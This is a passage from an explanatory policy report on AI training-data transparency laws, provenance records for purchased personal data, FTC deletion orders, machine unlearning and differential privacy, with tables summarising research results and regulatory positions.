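The appeal is about a temporary block, so a win for xAI would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. But if the court applies the strictest First Amendment test and finds that the law fails it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. That would include any future law requiring provenance records.

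### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duty began. All providers must fill in the same six-page template, which makes their answers easier to compare than California's free-form statements.

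How much a provider must reveal depends on the source. It must name large public datasets, which are those that make up more than 3% of the public data of one type, such as text or images, according to the Spanish government's open data site (datos.gob.es, 2025). For data licensed from copyright holders, a general description is enough. Brokers' files would normally count as private datasets from other third parties, a category that includes "data intermediaries" as an example in the template. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers have to list these datasets only if they are already publicly known.

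This is odd because the Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its notice on the template, suggests listing the main collections, "such as large private or public databases". The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, but the exception covers the datasets that outsiders have no other way to discover. The template also has no question about whether a dataset contains personal data. California asks about personal information but not about intermediaries, so each set of disclosures gives only part of the information needed to find brokered data.

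Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 measures for grading public summaries of training content, 27 of them on private data. By 12 January 2026 they had found only five summaries to grade. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues their work, now lists 80, of which 64 have been graded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which measures how far people can act on the information. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+, but it relies on openly available data, so its grades don't show that a developer with private suppliers could easily be as open.

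The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary and don't. This number is open to dispute because the list includes a small version of Gemini 3.1, which Google covers in its summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab objects to family-wide summaries because they hide differences in how the models were made, but that is a different problem from having no summary.

In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for the most relevant domain names. This omission is serious for brokered data because a list of domains is the simplest way to find out whether a developer's crawler copied people-search sites or voter registers republished online.

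### What developers write about bought data

The published wording on private suppliers is brief enough to fit in a table. It comes from OpenAI's California statement; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic's notice about model training; Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025); and Mistral's technical documentation, as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

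| Developer | Written for | Wording on private or purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | California | "data that we partner with third parties to access" |
| OpenAI | EU | "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Google | EU | "educational materials, scientific reasoning, and mathematics" |
| Anthropic | General notice | "Third Party Datasets that we purchase" |
| Inflection AI | California | "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" |
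| Mistral | Technical documentation | "non-public datasets licensed from third-parties" |

Anthropic is the most explicit about paying for data. Its notice lists purchased data alongside openly available datasets and those obtained through agreements, but doesn't identify what the company bought or from whom. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* found that Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 described only one individual dataset, the public web archive Common Crawl.

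OpenAI revealed more on the European form than in California, probably because the form has boxes to tick. OpenAI ticked yes when asked whether it had obtained private datasets from third parties, such as private database providers or data intermediaries. The answer would be yes whether it had obtained a database of chemical reactions or a file of consumer profiles. OpenAI says it filters public datasets and its own users' data to reduce personal information, but it leaves the comment box for private datasets empty.

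Google's list of subjects makes consumer profiles seem unlikely, but Google introduces it with "including", so it may be incomplete. Google used the same sentence for Gemma 4, a separate family of models. Either the two families share their private datasets or the sentence is a stock description.

### Supplier checks under FTC orders

The FTC's orders against location brokers come closer to requiring a provenance record because they cover consent as well as sources. The 2024 order against X-Mode and its successor Outlogic requires the company to assess each new supplier within 30 days, confirm that people consented to the collection, use and sale of their location data, and keep records of suppliers' answers. If people didn't consent, the company must stop using the data. Gravy Analytics accepted a similar supplier assessment programme.

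Anyone can read these orders, but the assessments they require stay in the company's files unless the FTC asks for them. The orders also bind only the companies that settled. An AI developer that buys location data from another broker has no duty under them, and one that buys from Outlogic can't demand to see the assessments unless its contract allows it.

Still, the orders are a useful precedent because they make the buyer responsible for what its supplier did. A company under an order like X-Mode's would take a considerable risk if it checked its suppliers as lightly as Mobilewalla did.

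### Voluntary standards and dataset labels

Companies that want to keep better records can follow the Data Provenance Standards, published in 2024 by the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Mastercard. The standards define fields that accompany a dataset and describe its source, how and when it was produced, and how others may use it. One field gives the location of the consent documents. The fields cover much of the sample record, but they describe the dataset as a whole, so they provide no code for one person's permission and no channel for withdrawing it.

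Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested in 2018 that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, a set of written answers about how it was made. The questions include whether the people in the data consented and whether they could later revoke that consent. Datasheets are voluntary, and documentation on the open web is patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a survey that found documentation pages for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

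Even when a label exists, it may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. On popular hosting sites, the licence was missing for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. The sites often listed a more permissive licence than the dataset's creator had chosen. By tracing datasets back to their creators, the auditors reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost when the datasets were copied.

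These were free, public datasets, whereas a company that pays for a file at least has a contract, so the rates can't be applied to brokers' files. A licence also covers only what a dataset's creator allows, not what the people in it agreed to, so a properly licensed dataset could still be full of personal data that nobody had permission to share.

In a later audit of 14,000 web domains, the same group found that website owners had begun to forbid AI crawlers. Within a year, new restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4 and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A record of training data therefore needs a date for each permission. Without dates, a reader could wrongly apply a new restriction to data collected before it, or an old permission to data collected after it ended.

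### Who could check a record?

Developers and brokers write their own provenance records, so the reliability of those records depends on the chance that somebody will catch an error. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI tool. A federal judge said the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could challenge the list because a lawsuit gives them access to documents and a judge to hear their objections, but a person whose phone appears in a purchased file usually doesn't know there is anything to sue about.

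Asking developers directly doesn't help much. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent requests for their own data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

An independent auditor with access to contracts, payments and files could do far more. The auditor could pick apps at random from a supplier's list, install them and compare their consent screens with the record. If 5% of the apps have no valid notice, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of five, the most that Mobilewalla typically checked, has only a 23% chance. Such an audit can show that a record matches the documents and the apps, but it can't rule out that the developer withheld a file, and old versions of an app may no longer be available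 to test.

Signed logs make later changes to a record detectable. Each handler computes a hash of the file and its record, then signs the hash with a key that only it holds. Each new entry also contains the hash of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. This can prove which company vouched for which version, and an outside timestamp can prove when. But a company can sign a false record. If the weather app never showed the notice, an entry saying that it did would still have a valid signature.

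Regulators could also compare developers' records with the broker registries, but only if brokers had to tell regulators in confidence which AI developers they sold to. If a broker reported a sale that the developer left out, one of them must be wrong. Matching records would confirm the sale, but not that the data was used to train a model.

A membership test on the model can show, under good conditions, that a broker's file was in the training data. It can't show who collected the data or what people agreed to, so it is most useful for detecting purchases that a developer left out of its record.

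The AI Office has no plans to trace individual records. Under the AI Act's preamble, the office should monitor whether providers meet the duty without assessing copyright compliance work by work. AI Accountability Lab reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summaries, and providers that fall short risk fines. Enforcement could produce fuller answers, but false answers on a complete form would be much harder to detect than missing ones.

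### An accurate record of bad consent

A record can be completely accurate and still describe data that nobody should have sold. The supplier that offered Gravy Analytics' users "some cash" could have attached an accurate picture of that screen, with dates, handlers and valid signatures. This would not have made the consent any better. The legal basis stated in a record is the company's opinion, and a court or regulator may disagree.

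The picture of the screen is still valuable because it shows the original wording, so someone else can see weaknesses in the consent that a field containing only "consent: yes" would hide. A buyer that has the wording also can't claim it didn't know. Buyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague records, which is the main argument for requiring records to include the wording.

### Trade secrets, cost and scale

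Developers object that a list of sources would help their competitors. In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later added that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect.

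California's lawyers answer that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Critics in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* object that xAI is claiming other people's personal data as its own proprietary information. Tech Policy Press adds that food, drug and car companies used similar arguments to fight disclosure rules for decades.

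California has the better argument about the summaries that developers publish now, which are too vague to help a rival, but that argument doesn't extend to a full provenance record. OpenAI and Anthropic published a few general paragraphs without obvious harm, which is little evidence of what would happen if they named every supplier. A rival might well want to know which obscure database improved a model. Developers could give the full record to a regulator in confidence and publish only the names of suppliers of personal data, since it would be hard to justify keeping a purchase of people's phone locations secret.

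A more practical objection is that compliance is burdensome. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists comprehensive documentation of datasets among the hardest parts of complying with AB 2013. The law has no exemption for small companies, and Goodwin (2026) warns that it may apply to companies that materially modify another developer's model. A startup that fine-tunes an open model can document only the data it added if the original developer never disclosed the rest.

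Storing permission records is a minor part of the cost of tracing data. Attaching a 16-byte permission code to each of X-Mode's 10 billion daily location points would add 160 gigabytes a day, or about 58 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's codes would cost roughly $1,200 a month, and using one code per phone would take far less space. Losing the data that lacks the required permissions would cost more than storage. No record-keeping system could have supplied the specific consents that Mobilewalla's prospective client asked for.

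The volume of data is a strong objection to tracing permissions for web pages. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads, and no one can record a person's permission for each scraped sentence when nobody asked for it. The objection is much weaker for purchased files, because each has a seller, a contract and a delivery date, and the buyer can refuse to pay until the seller provides a record of origin and permissions. Older purchases are harder to trace. OpenAI says Astra's crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and a developer that had bought files throughout such a period might find that some of the sellers no longer exist.

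## Can personal data be removed from a trained model, or kept from leaking?

A developer can be sure of removing someone's data from a trained model only by retraining without it or by destroying the model. Methods that need less computation, called *machine unlearning*, often leave the data hidden in the model. When researchers tried 19 of these methods on personal details from emails, 17 left more than half of the details recoverable with brief further training. Developers can also limit leaks in advance by adding random noise during training, a technique called *differential privacy*. This protects individual records well, but it makes language models less accurate and doesn't stop a model from making predictions about people.

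### Why deleting the record changes nothing

Suppose a broker calculates from 1,000 people's records that the average customer spends $50 a month on medicine. A woman who spends $250 asks the broker to delete her record. The broker deletes it, but the average it wrote down is still $50. To remove her effect, the broker has to recalculate the average without her, which gives (50,000 − 250) / 999, or $49.80.

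A broker can easily correct an average by subtracting one person's contribution, but a neural network has no separate contributions to subtract. Training adjusts the network's numbers in small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. The woman's record changed the network slightly, which altered the effect of every later record.

Deleting a record before removing it from the model can make the removal harder. Most unlearning methods need the data they are meant to remove, because they train the model on it in reverse or with different answers. A developer that has already deleted a broker's file can retrain on the remaining data, but it can't use those methods.

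### Five remedies

| Remedy | Mechanism | Cost | Proof of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the data | Start again from the remaining records | The full cost of training | Strong, if the developer knows where all the data was |
| Train in separable parts | Retrain only the part that used the record | Part of the cost of training, and some accuracy | Strong, on the same condition |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the finished model until it stops giving the data | Very low | Tests, which can miss what remains |
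| Output filter | Block certain answers before the user sees them | Very low | None, since the model is unchanged |
| Destroy the model | Delete every copy | The model's whole value | Strong, if nobody else has a copy |

Retraining is a serious obstacle mainly for large language models. A broker's scoring model may be small enough to retrain in minutes, so the broker could do it after every round of deletion requests.

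Retraining a model without certain personal data removes that data only from the new version. Anyone who downloaded an open model before the deletion still has the old version. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, 2025) describes an attack by someone who has both. The differences between the two versions indicate what the developer removed, and using them doubled the success of data extraction in some cases.

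In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions. With 20 equal parts, one deletion request means retraining one model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. But 100 requests spread at random would affect 19.9 of the 20 parts on average, so the developer would save almost no work. The method is therefore a poor fit for brokers in California, who collect deletion requests in batches. Each model also learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

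An output filter may be the only remedy a developer can apply the same day. It can catch a home address in a chatbot's answer, but it may miss one with the digits spelt out. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the filter out. A filter that blocks a person's name also blocks answers about everyone else with that name.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) defines the ideal result as a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the unwanted data. If D is the training data and D<sub>f</sub> is the part to remove, the retrained model's numbers are

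θ<sub>r</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> L(θ; D \ D<sub>f</sub>)

which means the numbers θ that make the loss L as small as possible on everything except D<sub>f</sub>. Unlearning tries to get close to that model without the cost of retraining. *FAME* (2025) cites research in which unlearning was more than 100,000 times as efficient. At that ratio, a developer facing a $10 million retraining bill could unlearn for less than $100.

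A common method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to increase its loss on the unwanted records, often while training it on other data to preserve its abilities. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or to prefer a substitute answer. Another method, RMU, scrambles the intermediate values the network calculates when it reads the unwanted text.

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term should cover only methods that aim to match a model retrained without the deleted data. It would call the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. The distinction matters for deletion rights because a model that refuses to discuss a person's data can still contain it.

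### Removing Enron's emails

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well unlearning removes personal details such as email addresses. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which an American regulator had made public. They then applied each unlearning method to 20% of the personal details and tried to recover those details by asking the model directly, adding examples to the prompt, and finally training the model a little further on 50 samples.

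The table gives the share of details the model produced under some of the methods. The last column is the model's score on questions about the news, which it was supposed to keep answering well.

| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
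| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| Prefer a substitute answer (DPO) | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Gradient ascent would have passed an audit based only on questions, but further training brought back almost as many details as the original model gave. Only RMU came close to the retrained model, and it lost most of its ability to answer news questions. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test fell much less, from 52.6 to 50.5, so a developer that checked only that test would have missed the damage. One method that replaced the correct details with random ones made things worse, and the model then gave 40.7% of the details in reply to direct questions.

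The right baseline is the retrained model's score rather than zero, because that model still gave 13.1% of the details after further training. Perhaps this is because many work addresses follow a pattern, so a model can guess them from a name. Llama may also have been trained on the Enron emails originally, which the researchers couldn't undo.

A second test avoids both problems by using the birthplaces and birth dates of invented authors. After further training, a model that had never been trained on these details got 2.1% right, while the model treated with gradient ascent got 26.2%. That gap is good evidence that the details were still in the treated model.

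Unlearning also affected people whose details the researchers had not selected. With one version of gradient ascent, further training recovered 53.1% of the selected details and 53.3% of the others. The method had apparently made the model worse at answering this kind of question in general. A company that used this method to honour one person's request might also suppress data that other people wanted it to keep.

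To train a model further, an attacker needs a copy of it or a service that lets customers fine-tune it, so the test is most relevant to open models.

### Rewording, missing names and repeated requests

Attackers can sometimes recover removed information without training the model further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when someone rephrased a question or translated it into another language. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns that removal can fail when the prompt leaves out the person's name. For example, a model that refuses to say where Alice Smith lives might still give her address when asked where the dentist who owns a certain boat lives.

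Brokers' files make it easy to reach removed information indirectly because they connect a person to relatives, addresses and devices. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) describes a test for this problem. Its 4,860 questions use text, one image or a pair of images to check for remaining information about a supposedly forgotten person, including through their links to people the model was not made to forget.

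Repeated requests are another difficulty. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran unlearning between six and 100 times in a row on two open models. Some combinations of method and settings ruined performance on the data the models were supposed to keep, and in the worst cases further training could not repair it. Under California's 45-day request cycle, a developer that unlearned after each round would reach six rounds in about nine months.

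Xu and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on removed text largely returned after one round of training on that text. This is weak evidence that the data had remained in the model, since any model can learn a text from a fresh copy. Training on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, which is stronger evidence that some of the data had remained.

Newer unlearning methods do less damage to a model's other abilities. The method in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) first weakens the unwanted associations, then brings the model's other answers back towards those of the original model. At the same level of forgetting, it preserved more of the model's other abilities than the alternatives did. Reducing this damage is a separate problem from making the removal permanent.

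### What epsilon means for one person

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any record can affect a model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much difference a single record can make to the trained model, and delta (δ) is a tiny extra allowance. If both were zero, no record could make any difference, and the model would learn nothing.

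Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's record was in the training data, then studies the finished model. Leaving delta aside, the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>:

| Epsilon | Largest factor | Highest probability the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |

If a model is trained with a differential privacy epsilon of 0.1, an attacker learns almost nothing about whether a person's data was included. At an epsilon of 8, an attacker could become nearly certain in the worst case, though real attackers may learn far less.

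Differential privacy also makes deletion less urgent. If epsilon is small, removing the woman's record would change little, because the model would have been nearly the same without it. But the guarantee is weaker when many people's records are removed together. An epsilon of 0.1 for one person can grow to 10 for a group of 100.

### Training with noise

The usual method changes each step of ordinary training:

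1. The program picks a random batch of records and works out how each one would adjust the model.
2. It shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, so an unusual record can't have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds up the adjustments, adds random noise and updates the model with the average.
4. It keeps a running total of epsilon over all the steps.

Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the pattern shared by many records grows. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages, and the resulting model has an epsilon of at most 2.

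Google then gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorised text, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model trained without noise had memorised some.

The guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If ten people-search sites list the same woman and her entries fall into ten passages, the formal limit for her rises from 2 to as much as 20, which guarantees almost no protection. To protect people, a broker would first have to use identity resolution to group all of each person's records.

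### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise added during training may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 was also trained with newer methods.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before those articles existed.

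In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learnt facts that appeared 15 times over the whole training run. At an epsilon of 30 it needed 900 appearances, and at 13 or below it learnt none, even with 900. These thresholds don't apply to a large model trained with much bigger batches, since VaultGemma learnt some facts at an epsilon of 2.

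For personal data, the method is meant to keep a model from learning rare facts, such as a private person's address. But the models tended to make up an answer when they hadn't learned the fact, so someone who asked for a stranger's address might get a wrong one and act on it.

### Predictions that noise does not prevent

Differential privacy hides whether a person was in the data. It is designed to preserve patterns that many people share, and brokers' predictions depend on those patterns. If a retailer trains its pregnancy model with strong differential privacy (an epsilon of 0.1), the model can still learn that pregnant customers buy unscented lotion. The retailer can then use the model to predict that a woman who buys some may be pregnant.

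Exact retraining has the same limit, because the new model would still give the woman almost the same score. The predictions would stop only if the company stopped scoring her or lost access to her purchase records.

Adding noise during training also doesn't protect records that a customer feeds to a finished model, such as a purchased file that an agency asks a chatbot to summarise. Du and colleagues point out that automated profiling and similar misuse don't depend on sensitive training data, so methods that protect such data may not prevent it. Adding noise only during fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model memorised in its original training.

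### Does a model contain personal data?

A right to deletion may extend beyond the database to the model itself if the model contains personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store fragments of text and relationships between them, not personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

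Google's position is similar. *VaultGemma* says in a footnote that a model doesn't contain a copy of its training data, but that in certain cases it is "statistically able to generate such training data". That distinction matters little to the person the data describes. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but it still holds information about the people named in it. Google's argument is stronger for a small scoring formula, because nobody could recover a record from it.

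California's AB 1008 covers personal information regardless of format, including in AI systems capable of outputting it. The law doesn't say how a company should delete information from such a system. Because the wording refers to what a system can output, a developer might argue that a good filter is enough. A court familiar with the Enron results might disagree if users could get around the filter.

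The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, chose a risk-based test in its Opinion 28/2024. Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion after a dispute over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had to delete the data it processed between May and August 2024, but Mireshghallah and Li report that data already built into Grok's models can't be removed.

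Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. VaultGemma would have a good case for counting as anonymous. An open model that had only been trained to output "I don't know" probably would not, since further training takes little compute and anyone can do it.

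The opinion also covers models whose developers broke the law in training them:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too |
| Another company uses that model | It should have made an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful |
| The developer makes the model truly anonymous | The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, unless it processes new personal data |

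Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase data and, in serious cases, the model. A company that licenses a model trained on a broker's file therefore has reason to ask where the file came from. Under the more lenient rule for anonymous models, a developer could train on unlawfully bought data, anonymize the model and keep using it, though regulators could still fine the developer for the training.

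Courts have disagreed about a related question in copyright law, whether a trained model can count as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were copies. A week earlier, the English High Court had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model that didn't store the photographs was not an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither decides what counts as personal data. The Munich reasoning would help a person whose address a chatbot repeats word for word, but not someone whose record only affected a score.

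### Orders to delete models

American regulators have mostly avoided the question of whether personal data can be removed from a trained model by ordering companies to delete the models and algorithms built from it. In the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms built even partly from Facebook users' data. In 2021 it gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete models trained on users' photos. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the company reported a year later that it had done so. CyberScoop counted five such cases through the 2023 Amazon settlements, one of which covered algorithms built from Ring customers' videos.

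In January 2025, the FTC finalized the clearest order about brokered data, which concerns Gravy Analytics and Venntel (FTC, 2025). DataGuidance reports that the companies had to delete old location data and any data products developed from it. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines those products as any model, algorithm or derived data built even partly on locations collected without proper consent, including audience segments and other predictions. An order like this avoids the problems of unlearning because the company doesn't have to separate one person's influence from another's.

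But the definition covers only products in the two companies' "custody or control". If a retailer trained its own model on Gravy's data, the order doesn't require the retailer to destroy that model. The order also doesn't count data used for federal agencies' national security purposes as location data, so products built only on that data seem not to be covered.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, contrary to its own privacy policy. The settlement didn't require anyone to delete anything. On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though still possible, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes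 and Whitford, 2026).

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified the deletion of the data to the FTC in April 2026 and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had deleted the models. The only published evidence is the company's own word, as it was with Everalbum. Clarifai also didn't say how long it had used the models, so it may have benefited from them for years before deleting them.

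In May 2026 the FTC proposed a settlement that would let the location broker Kochava keep its old location data if it de-identified the data or made it non-sensitive, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). That is a weak remedy for detailed location traces, because AI agents can identify the people behind some of them for a few dollars. A separate private settlement from November 2025 restricts Kochava's use of data for machine learning. Such a restriction costs a company far less than destroying a finished model, and nobody has to prove afterwards that the data is gone.
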